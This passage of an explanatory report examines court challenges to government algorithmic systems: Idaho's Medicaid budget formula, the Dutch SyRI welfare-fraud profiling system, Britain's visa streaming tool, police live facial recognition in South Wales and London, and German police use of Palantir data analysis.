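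Judge Lynn Winmill described how the software calculated one plaintiff's budget in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). For the plaintiff, called K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments. Some of the inputs were scores from a 20-page booklet, which assessors copied onto worksheets and added up by hand. Winmill noted that a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

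In July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare changed the starting sum and the weights in its budget formula. Many budgets fell, some by more than half, and the letters to participants listed the new amount but no reason for the cut. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, says on its page about the lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that the department refused to disclose the formula, calling it a "trade secret". The lawsuit began in January 2012.

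The plaintiffs soon won an injunction that restored their earlier budgets. In March 2014 Winmill extended it to everyone in the programme, which restored about $16 million in assistance, Boise State Public Radio (2014) reported. A federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that the letters were inadequate, because people cannot contest a cut without knowing the reason for it.

### The 2016 ruling on the formula

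Once the participants' lawyers could examine the formula, they found that the department had built it on poor data. The department had started with 3,512 participant records and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the others lacked payment data or had identity numbers that matched nobody, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The software used 733 records, about a fifth of the original set.

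The department answered that the remaining sample was statistically significant, and that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill replied that an average can look fine while hundreds of people get too little. The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to between 10 and 15 per cent of participants. Employees had previously reviewed contested budgets by hand and raised 62 per cent of them, but the department ended those reviews. It also never checked how many people were getting too little. A manager testified that the department had meant to test the formula regularly but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

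The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, which broadly means a fair procedure. Benefits that someone already receives count as property. To decide how much procedure is due, American courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely an error is and whether further safeguards would prevent it, and what those safeguards would cost the government. On 28 March 2016 Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily.

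The appeals process could not make up for the errors. Participants had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", but nobody had defined the phrase. The department gave no reasons when it turned down a first request for review, and it barred participants from using the scoring booklet at hearings because a publisher held the copyright. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help.

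Winmill did not ban the formula. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair it, and he thought an agreed solution would be better than one he imposed. He gave the department 90 days to submit plans for improving and testing the formula, defining "health and safety", giving participants access to the booklet and finding a competent helper for each appeal. He ruled for the department on one point, dismissing the claim that budget limits in themselves discriminated against people with developmental disabilities.

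### A replacement that never arrived

The parties settled, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new formula, which it aimed to finish within two years. Until it was ready, the old formula would stay in use, but participants could keep an earlier budget if it was higher. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* tells participants that their budgets will stay at the highest level they have had since July 2011.

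The department missed the target and then the June 2022 deadline that Winmill had set. It had chosen a new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, with help from a working group that included the participants' lawyers. But the state had accepted extra federal money under a 2021 pandemic law, on condition that it not use the money to replace its own spending on home and community care. Just before the launch, federal officials told the department how this condition applied to the new assessment. The department understood that it would have to run both the old and new assessments at the same time, and decided to wait until the condition expired in 2024.

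Meanwhile, the publisher of the new assessment refused to let participants see its manual. The department argued that its budget letters would tell people all they needed to know for an appeal. In 2023 the court ruled that participants in some budget appeals must be able to get the manual or information from it, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to choose another assessment.

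In the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025), Winmill held the department in civil contempt. Here too the department argued that it had not violated any court order. The argument had some merit, because in 2017 Winmill had approved the settlement aloud but forgotten to sign the written order that included its terms. He now entered that order retroactively. He also relied on the 2022 deadline, which he had clearly ordered.

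The judge called the contempt decision a close one. He found that the department had made serious efforts and that nobody had foreseen the trouble over the manual. He faulted it for deciding on its own to delay instead of looking for money to run both assessments or asking him for more time. As a penalty, he ordered it to pay a year of the participants' legal fees for monitoring the settlement. He refused their request to change how budgets worked in the meantime because he thought the change would delay the replacement further. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" meant to reform whole departments.

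In late 2024 Winmill appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out a settlement and reports to the judge. The department was still choosing an assessment in September 2025, and the ACLU of Idaho reported no new system as of November. The interim protections and the formula that Winmill held unconstitutional have therefore lasted much longer than the planned two years.

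### Why Arkansas took months and Idaho years

Arkansas had failed to tell the public about its formula, and it could fix that by publishing the formula and listening to objections. Griffen's order did not require the department to prove that the formula gave people the right number of care hours, so the department could adopt the same formula again. The ban lasted 147 days, partly because of confusion over whether the department could proceed.

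Winmill had found that Idaho's formula produced unreliable budgets, so publishing it would not have fixed the problem. The department needed better data, a new assessment, regular tests and a workable appeals process. Federal officials also had to approve the change, and a publisher controlled the manual. In MuckRock's *In case after case, courts reshape the rules around AI*, Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that some agencies in this position do not know how to repair their formulas, while others find that the problem did not suit an automated system in the first place.

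However, procedural defects can be slow to fix. Idaho also had to write a letter telling people why their budgets had fallen. Winmill rejected its third attempt in 2016, four years into the lawsuit. Some of the later delay was the department's own choice.

Idaho's slower case protected recipients better in one respect, because they have been able to keep their old budgets for more than a decade, while the Arkansas ban stopped new enrolment and ended with the same formula back in use. But Idaho's budgets pay for care from private providers, and the settlement did not stop the legislature from cutting those providers' rates. In 2026 the legislature cut them by $21.8 million a year from July, reversing part of a raise it had approved in 2022. Some lawmakers said the raise had been meant partly for the new budget formula, which had never arrived, according to News From The States (2026). One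 provider warned that the cuts could force some providers to close.

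## The Netherlands and Britain: two scoring systems that governments gave up

In 2020 the Dutch and British governments stopped using algorithmic systems that campaigners had challenged in court. The Dutch government lost its case in February, decided not to appeal, and gave up SyRI, a system that searched for possible welfare fraud. In August, before the High Court had heard the British case, the Home Office, which handles immigration, suspended software that sorted visa applications. Both governments had an easier choice than Arkansas, where the department said it could not award care hours without its formula.

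### How SyRI picked out residents

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* ("system risk indication"), combined records that public bodies already held. Bodies such as a city council, the tax administration and the benefits agencies could jointly ask the social affairs minister to run it on a particular neighbourhood. The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, housing, debts and education. In 2014 the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, warned that there was "hardly any personal data" that SyRI could not process, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020).

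The judgment in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI worked. A separate organisation merged the files and replaced names and addresses with codes. Software then compared the coded records with a risk model, a set of warning signs chosen in advance. Each sign added points, rarer signs added more, and only cases above a fixed threshold counted as potential hits. The organisation decoded these and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who removed false alarms. The minister then issued a risk report on each remaining person.

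One warning sign was low water use. A woman who claims the higher benefit for people living alone but uses very little water may be living with a partner at another address. Or she may collect rainwater, live frugally or have a broken meter. An agency had to investigate before it could reduce her benefit because of a risk report. But the report could stay on a register for two years, the police and prosecutors could ask for it, and nobody had to tell her that it existed.

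### A law for an existing practice

Dutch agencies had been linking records this way long before SyRI had its own law. In 2005 a project called Waterproof compared water consumption with the living situations of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. The Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised it, and investigators moved the work into a more closed system they called the "black box". Between 2008 and 2014 the government ran 160 joint anti-fraud projects, and 22 of them used SyRI or a forerunner.

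A 2004 law already required some agencies to share data, but Parliament gave SyRI a specific legal basis only from January 2014, by amending the SUWI Act, a statute on benefits administration. Maranke Wieringa, a researcher at Utrecht University, told AlgorithmWatch that the government had passed the amendment to get around the privacy objections to Waterproof. SyRI therefore had statutory authority before anyone sued, and the dispute was about whether the statute itself violated human rights.

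### The judgment of February 2020

A coalition that included civil-liberties groups, an association of psychotherapy practices and two writers sued the Dutch state in March 2018, and FNV, a large trade union, joined later. The court found the two writers' claims inadmissible, but Dutch law allows interest groups to sue on behalf of the people they represent. The groups could therefore challenge the legislation itself without basing the case on a resident whom SyRI had flagged. Such a person would have been hard to find because the state did not notify people.

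Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. A government may interfere with it only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition means that the intrusion must be proportionate to the aim and that no less intrusive method would achieve it.

The Hague District Court accepted much of the state's argument. It agreed that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government should use new technology for it. The state had put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute these figures. The claimants argued that SyRI could not be necessary because it had produced no results. The court rejected this because Article 8 did not require the state to prove in advance that the system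 worked.

The state lost because it kept the risk model secret. It argued that people would change their behaviour if they knew the warning signs. It also described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, while the claimants described it as a dragnet that used deep learning, a form of machine learning. The judges could not check either description. They accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but the law allowed it to.

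Because the warning signs were secret, a resident could hardly contest a risk report, and nobody outside the government could check whether the model singled out poor people or immigrants. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The analysts' review did not solve the lack of transparency, because how they made the final selection was also secret.

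The state's worry about fraudsters has some merit, although it is weaker for a sign like low water use, which was already well known. The court wrote that the law needed either insight into the model or further safeguards to make up for the lack of it, so it did not insist on full publication. An independent review before each project might have been such a safeguard. Under the SyRI law, each agency judged only whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body assessed the combined data. The committee that advised the minister consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

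On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the groups and the people they represented. The ruling covered many people, because one of the groups, Privacy First, acts for the privacy of all Dutch citizens. The judgment contains no injunction, although AlgorithmWatch reported that the court had ordered an immediate halt. The court also refused to order the state to disclose its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. It left in force section 64 of the SUWI Act, a general power to share data to fight fraud, which became important later.

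### Why the state did not appeal

The court counted five SyRI projects since the law took effect. AlgorithmWatch reports that the government carried out only two and cancelled the other three. It also cites a 2019 finding by the newspaper de Volkskrant that SyRI had not detected any new cases of fraud.

In Capelle aan den IJssel, a town next to Rotterdam, SyRI produced 137 risk reports, which pointed to 41 addresses. Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs responsible for the system, told the MP Buitenweg in *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (2019) that the reports played no part in the town's investigations because someone had filled in data fields incorrectly. A draft of the project's final report gave a different explanation, that most of the information was already known or out of date. The ministry had published this draft by mistake, and the final version left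 out how many investigations had followed. In her answers to further questions from Buitenweg (2020), Van Ark effectively apologised for the confusion, could not establish why the text had changed, and confirmed that, as far as she could trace, no investigations had followed.

Cities had also begun to drop SyRI. Rotterdam's mayor ended a project in the summer of 2019 because it "went too far", DutchNews.nl (2020) reported. Several other municipalities stopped that year under pressure from the lawsuit, according to Privacy First's *SyRI risk profiling*, although Privacy First was one of the claimants and had reason to credit the case.

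Van Ark announced on 23 April 2020 that the state would not appeal. Her letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), attributes the decision partly to SyRI's failure to prove itself, although its poor results had not persuaded the court. No SyRI projects were running, no new requests had come in for some time, and the ministry would not process any new ones. Van Ark still wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards, and she wrote that the agencies' other joint fraud checks should continue.

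### Neighbourhood checks after SyRI

Those checks belonged to the National Steering Group for Intervention Teams (LSI in Dutch), which had coordinated joint fraud investigations since 2003 and could use SyRI as one of its tools. In December 2022, *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with the Dutch programme Argos, reported that LSI projects were still profiling residents in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. It reported that the warning signs included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. Agencies also analysed water and electricity use, bank accounts and debts. A mother of three in Zaandam, where a project had targeted a block of flats, said that inspectors searched the family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

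Lighthouse Reports called this a slightly adapted SyRI, and members of the coalition that had sued over SyRI agreed. Officials at the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid told ministers in an internal note, *Evaluatie LSI 2023* (2023), that the journalists had drawn an unjustified link and that the LSI worked very differently from SyRI.

Continuing the LSI projects did not violate the judgment, because they relied on section 64, which the court had expressly left in force. But the projects shared some of the faults that the court had found in SyRI. The ministry commissioned outside researchers, and the minister, Van Hijum, summarised their findings for parliament in *Onderzoeken uitgevoerd ten behoeve van de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024). The researchers found that the agencies paid too little attention to whether a project as a whole was necessary and justified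 the intrusion, did not know enough about how their partners selected the data they shared, and had not taken sufficient measures against discrimination.

The government stopped these projects gradually. In November 2023 it told parliament that existing neighbourhood projects would continue but that it would start no new ones until it had finished a privacy assessment, according to the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023). Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* prematurely described this as a halt to all such projects. A year later, almost five years after the SyRI judgment, Van Hijum reported that the last ones had ended and that the LSI would start no more while it was still working on the privacy and discrimination problems.

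### The data-sharing law of 2025

The day after Van Ark's letter, the government sent parliament a bill on data sharing between public bodies, the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (WGS), or Data Processing by Partnerships Act. The timing made it look like a replacement for SyRI. FNV and a council representing benefit recipients, both participants in the SyRI case, feared it would lead to a scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the authorities falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Computable reported that the data protection authority had opposed several drafts.

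The Senate passed an amended version of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS) on 18 June 2024, according to Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS) deel 1* (2024), and it took effect on 1 March 2025. The Act covers four existing partnerships, which deal mainly with organised crime, money laundering and people with complex problems, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The LSI is not one of them, so the WGS does not bring SyRI back or give the neighbourhood projects a new legal basis. It does let other partnerships combine personal data on a large scale, but unlike the SyRI law, it requires partnerships to notify people when exchanging their data.

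### Britain's visa tool

From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applicants green, amber or red. The rating depended partly on nationality and affected how officials handled the application, according to EPIC's *UK Government Agrees to Stop Using ‘Visa Streaming’ Algorithm* (2020). The public learned of the tool from the media only in mid-2019, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *UK Home Office visa application streaming algorithm*.

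In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, applied for judicial review of the Home Office's visa algorithm with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. According to Trendall's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020), JCWI asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful and suspend it until the Home Office had reviewed it properly. JCWI argued that the tool was irrational and discriminated in breach of the Equality Act 2010, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).

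Officials decided each application, but JCWI's barristers argued that the software's ratings encouraged confirmation bias, as Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) explains. An official who sees a red rating may look harder for reasons to refuse, and may find them in an application that would have passed with a green one.

On 3 August 2020 the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would suspend the tool from 7 August, "pending a redesign of the process". The Home Office would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality in the redesign. It also promised to assess how any new system would affect equality and data protection, and to disclose those assessments. It told the BBC that it had already been reviewing the tool, and it rejected Foxglove's description of it as "speedy boarding for white people".

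JCWI called this the first successful challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system in Britain, according to SCL's *Home Office to change “visa-streaming” algorithm* (2020). Monckton Chambers called it the first known successful challenge, which cannot be right worldwide because the SyRI judgment came six months earlier and the ruling against Idaho's formula four years earlier.

No court decided whether the tool was unlawful. The Home Office may have had a defence, because immigration rules already treat nationalities differently, for instance in deciding who needs a visa. A judgment could have clarified when such differences become unlawful discrimination. Without one, the next challenger has no ruling to rely on, and people whom the tool rated red have no finding that their applications were mishandled. The settlement also did not end automated sorting. The Home Office expected to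 have a redesigned system by autumn, and its promise did not rule out using nationality again.

### What made it possible to stop

Neither government depended on its system. Dutch agencies could still investigate fraud under section 64, and British officials could decide visa applications without a colour rating. Ending SyRI would not cost the Dutch government savings on the scale of Robodebt's A$1.7 billion or stop anyone's income or care.

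Organisations brought both cases, so neither depended on one person with the time and money to sue. The visa challenge was also fairly cheap to support, with the Digital Freedom Fund contributing €35,702. The Home Office conceded about two months after JCWI filed its claim, while the SyRI claimants waited more than 22 months for a judgment. But by then the visa tool had been in use for five years, and for most of that time outsiders could not challenge it because they did not know about it.

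An agency that withdraws a system before judgment avoids a precedent and keeps more freedom to decide what to do next. The Australian government had done something similar in 2019, when it reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero and her test case ended without a ruling. Challengers also have good reason to accept a withdrawal, because it stops the system quickly and they might lose in court. But people affected by similar systems elsewhere lose out. After the SyRI judgment, the Dutch employee insurance agency and the tax authority reassessed their own fraud-detection systems, according to AlgorithmWatch. They could compare those systems with the court's reasoning, but the British settlement gave other agencies no such reasoning to use.

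## South Wales: police facial recognition after a finding of unlawfulness

On 11 August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. It granted a declaration but did not order the force to stop using the technology. The force rewrote its policies, helped commission an accuracy test, and was using the technology again in 2022. By 2026, London's police were planning fixed facial recognition cameras in the West End, and Parliament had still not passed a law specifically about them.

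### From the camera to a police stop

Live facial recognition checks passers-by against a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In South Wales, the police compiled the watchlist mainly from custody photographs. Software measures the face in each photograph and stores the measurements as a set of numbers called a biometric template. A camera on a van or pole films the street, and the software makes a template of each face in the video and compares it with every template on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert.

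An officer then compares the two images. If the officer thinks they show the same person, nearby colleagues may stop that person. In South Wales, the software almost immediately deleted the template and face image of anyone who did not match, but the force kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the watchlist includes a man wanted for robbery. He walks past in poor light and scores 0.58, so no officer gets an alert. His brother follows in better light and scores 0.61, so officers stop him. With a threshold of 0.57, officers would have got an alert for the wanted man, but they would also have got more false alerts.

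A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the software used in South Wales and London. With 10,000 people on the list, about one in 6,000 passers-by who were not on it triggered a false alert. With 1,000 on the list, the rate was about one in 60,000, because the software made a tenth as many comparisons for each face.

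Even at low rates like these, most alerts can be wrong because very few passers-by are on the list. In roughly a year of deployments up to June 2018, an older version of the software gave South Wales Police 290 alerts, of which 208 (72 per cent) were false.

### The force wins in 2019

South Wales Police started using the system in May 2017 and had deployed it about 50 times at large public events by April 2019. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people the police had no interest in.

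Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he had passed the cameras twice in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The force could not check whether it had scanned him, but it accepted his account. He sued in October 2018 with the support of the campaign group Liberty.

There was no statute on live facial recognition, so the police relied on the common law, which is law developed by judges and gives them a general power to collect and store information for policing. They could also cite a 1984 Act on police powers for the watchlists. The rules for using the system came from data protection law, a government code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies.

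On 4 September 2019 two judges of the Divisional Court, part of the High Court, dismissed the claim. They held that the force had the power to use the system and that the existing rules were sufficient. They thought it neither necessary nor practical for legislation to spell out exactly when police could use the system. Bridges appealed but no longer disputed this power, so the appeal was about the quality of the rules, which the force could improve without a new Act.

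### What the Court of Appeal decided

Bridges succeeded on three of his five grounds. The first concerned Article 8, the right to private life, which was also the basis for the SyRI ruling. A law that permits interference with that right must not leave officials so much discretion that its scope depends on their will.

The Court of Appeal rejected the force's comparison of its cameras to ordinary photography and CCTV, because this technology was new and automatically processed sensitive data about large numbers of people, most of whom were of no interest to the police. It found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One document allowed them to list "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone. The force's lawyer could find hardly anything in its policies about where to place the cameras, beyond a description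 of the events where it had already used them.

The second successful ground followed from the first. The law required the force to assess the risks that this kind of data processing poses to people's rights. In its assessment, the force assumed that its use of the system complied with Article 8, so it did not address the risks created by the officers' wide discretion.

The third was about the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The force had never properly checked its software for bias. The manufacturer refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose full details of the faces it had used to train the software. An officer had reviewed past alerts and seen no bias, but he could not calculate an error rate for each group because he knew only who had triggered an alert, not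 how many people from each group had walked past. The force also argued that officers checked every match, but the judges replied that people misidentify faces too. They found that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, but they did not find that it was.

Bridges lost on proportionality, the question of whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, and that it did not become weightier because thousands of others had experienced it too. But they stressed that he had challenged two particular deployments, and accepted that in a challenge to a general policy, a court might have to weigh the policy's effect on everyone. His other unsuccessful ground concerned a policy document required by a 2018 Act. The Act was not yet in force on the dates of the two deployments, and South Wales Police had since revised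 the document.

### What the declaration required

Both sides agreed that a declaration was the only remedy needed, but they could not agree on its wording, and the court chose the force's version. The declaration stated that the force had broken the law on the two dates "and on an ongoing basis". It set no deadline, and the force did not need a judge's approval for its new policies before it resumed using facial recognition.

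The declaration still had practical consequences. If the force had kept using the old policies, the next person it scanned could have sued and relied on the judgment. Other forces also had reason to pay attention, because lower courts in England and Wales must follow the Court of Appeal. The Australian tribunal's rulings on Robodebt had neither effect.

South Wales Police decided not to appeal. Its chief constable called the ruling "a judgment that we can work with", according to Biometric Update's *Live biometric facial recognition use by South Wales Police ruled unlawful*. ITV's *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reported that the force paused its use of the technology after the judgment. But the Caerphilly Observer attributed the gap in use in 2021 to Covid-19, so the ruling may not have been the only reason for the pause.

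The force announced trial deployments in Cardiff for 19 March 2022, 19 months after the ruling (Jacques, 2022, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*). ITV reports that the police decided to resume fully in April 2023, when the accuracy test came out, but they were already running operational deployments in Cardiff in the summer of 2022.

### New policies and an accuracy test

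Chief Inspector Scott Lloyd described the changes to a cross-party group of the Welsh parliament in June 2023. According to Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition*, he said that the force had amended its policies and that the surveillance camera code had changed in August 2021 to reflect parts of the judgment. The College of Policing, the professional body for police, had issued national guidance.

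The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software's accuracy. In July and August 2022 its researchers sent test subjects through the crowds at five deployments in London and Cardiff. They later ran the video against their own watchlists, one of which had 178,000 faces. At a threshold of 0.6 the software recognised 89 per cent of the subjects who were on a list, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between sexes or ethnic groups. At the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 the software made more false matches, and significantly more Black subjects than Asian or white subjects were falsely matched.

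The result at 0.6 is reassuring, but only seven subjects had a false match at that setting, too few to rule out a modest difference between groups. Lloyd also acknowledged that police might accept a lower level of accuracy to find a particular target, which could put the software in the range where the laboratory found a racial imbalance.

The timing is harder to defend, because the force resumed live trials several months before the laboratory collected its data. The Court of Appeal had already said that the equality duty applied to trials too, and that checking for bias was arguably even more important before or during a trial. The need for a realistic test is a fair argument for filming real crowds, but the test did not depend on officers stopping anyone, because the researchers kept their subjects off the police watchlists and analysed the video afterwards.

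### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge after facial recognition mistook him for his brother, who was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. Thompson is a Black man who volunteers with a group that works to keep young people away from violence. The officers doubted that he was the man on their list, but they questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

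Thompson sued that May together with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the force asked within two weeks to suspend the case while it carried out a policy review it had decided on before the lawsuit. The force accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and might seem to allow more than it intended. A judge granted the pause, and the force published a new policy on 11 September 2024.

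The claimants then dropped their challenge to the old policy. The settlement included a payment to Thompson, and no court decided whether the force had treated him lawfully. The case continued against the new policy, with a hearing on 27 and 28 January 2026.

By then the case depended only on whether the policy gave officers so much discretion that they could use the cameras arbitrarily. The claimants accepted that the force had the power to use facial recognition, and they did not argue that its use was disproportionate. They used an analysis by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, to argue that the police could use the cameras in virtually any busy area of London.

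The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to LBC, the judges held that the policy on live facial recognition (LFR) gave people "an adequate indication of the circumstances in which LFR will be used". They stressed that they were not deciding whether the police should use it. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) notes that the challenge was framed so narrowly that it left significant questions unanswered.

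### More cameras, and a law still to come

South Wales Police had deployed its cameras about 50 times by April 2019 and 70 times by June 2023. The Caerphilly Observer counted more than 150 deployments by about August 2025, which means more in those last two years than in the previous six. Arrests grew much more slowly. The force counted 61 before the appeal and 75 by June 2023, and the newspaper later reported 93. If the counts are comparable, the last 80 or so deployments led to 18 arrests. In March 2026 the force was preparing to use the cameras in Neath and Swansea (Gregory, 2026, *South Wales Police to deploy live facial recognition in Neath and Swansea*).

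In London, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). South Wales scanned slightly more faces in its first 50 deployments, though the Croydon figure may count a daily commuter many times. The London police plan to install dozens of fixed cameras in the city centre by the end of 2026. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reported that these would scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day.

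British Transport Police, which covers the railways, also ran a trial in London. It scanned more than half a million faces and produced one false alert and no arrests, according to Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*. The false-alert rate was far lower than in the laboratory's test with 10,000 faces on the watchlist.

The government opened a consultation on police use of facial recognition and other biometrics in early December 2025, according to the APCC (2025), which represents police and crime commissioners. By June 2026 the government had committed to a dedicated legal framework, according to Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, who wanted the Metropolitan Police to pause until the law was in place. IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout Despite Calls for Regulation* (2026) reported that the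 force was going ahead with the West End cameras in September, while legislation was still pending. The High Court had upheld the force's policy five months earlier, so going ahead did not defy a court.

### Did the ruling improve the practice or help it spread?

There is good evidence that practice improved in South Wales. The force had to write down who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go, and it finally had independent evidence about bias. In August 2025 the data protection regulator, the ICO, gave the force's arrangements mostly high ratings but asked for more consistent records of how long it keeps data (*Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report*, 2025). Less of the drop in false alerts can be credited to the ruling, because Mansfield measured it after the manufacturer had released better software.

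The improvement is less certain elsewhere. According to Computer Weekly, Essex Police used the laboratory's results to justify a threshold of 0.6, even though the force used a different company's software. A similarity score of 0.6 in one product may not mean the same thing in another. Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes the laboratory's test of a second live system, and each force needs this kind of evidence for its own software.

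Police also use a national system that compares images with police photographs after an incident. After learning that it was biased, police chiefs raised its match threshold, which reduced the bias significantly but cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained about losing leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Bridges case did not concern this system, but the equality duty covers it too. The Home Office has since asked the police inspectorate to examine the problem, according to its summary of the *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*.

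The judgment also helped the police to expand. Both sides had presented the Bridges case partly as a way to get court guidance before a national rollout. The judges identified the gaps in the rules and accepted that published local policies could fill them. In 2022 a senior South Wales officer said the force's revised policies were "designed to withstand the most robust legal challenge", and in 2026 the London policy survived a legal challenge.

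But the ruling probably did not cause the expansion. If Bridges had lost his appeal, forces could have used the cameras just as widely under the vaguer rules of 2017. His victory made them meet some conditions first, but none limited how many people they could scan. Neither his case nor Thompson and Carlo's settled whether scanning hundreds of thousands of people a day is proportionate. Bridges lost on proportionality partly because he had challenged only two deployments, and Thompson and Carlo did not raise it.

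## Germany: police data analysis before and after the constitutional ruling

German state parliaments have passed several laws on police data analysis, while Britain still has no statute on live facial recognition. Most of the German laws came after the police had obtained the software. Police in Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria used it before their states had a specific law, and Baden-Württemberg signed a contract almost eight months before its parliament voted. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down statutes, held that the laws of Hesse and Hamburg gave the police too much freedom. New laws and new complaints followed the ruling, which did not require Hesse to switch off its system.

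### What the software shows an officer

These states chose Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir. Police forces keep their records in separate databases. Without Gotham, an officer who wants everything on one person has to search them one by one. Gotham joins the databases and lets the officer search for links between people, places, objects and events.

Hesse's police data platform is called hessenDATA. The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes three databases that supplied the platform automatically: one on criminal investigations, one for managing police cases of every kind, and one of information kept for future investigations. The platform also used phone connection data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. Officers could add records from other authorities in particular cases.

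Suppose a social worker reports a stolen bicycle, and the police store her name, address and phone number in the case management system. A year later they seize the phone of a teenage robbery suspect she works with and find her number in it. The software can match the number to the bicycle report and show her as one of the suspect's contacts. She will probably never learn of the search. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, the Society for Civil Rights), said in heise's interview *Police data analysis* that social workers, journalists and defence lawyers are especially likely to turn up this way, because their jobs bring them into contact with people in police files.

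The police have good reasons to want such a tool. Hesse's government pointed to a series of murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, during which information had not flowed properly between police systems. DW's *German police expands use of Palantir surveillance software* (2025) reports that after an attack on the Israeli consulate in Munich in September 2024, a police union official said the software had helped officers reconstruct movements and quickly bring the situation under control.

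### Hesse bought first and legislated second

Hesse bought Gotham in 2017. In June 2018 the state parliament added section 25a to its police law, mainly to take proper account of privacy rights. The Constitutional Court later described the section as a legal framework for something the police were already doing. Hamburg passed a nearly identical provision in December 2019, but its police never used it.

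Both laws allowed analysis either to avert a danger or to prevent serious crimes as a precaution. At the court hearing in December 2022, Hesse's interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access to the platform and that the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Around 2,000 of those cases concerned a danger and 12,000 were precautionary.

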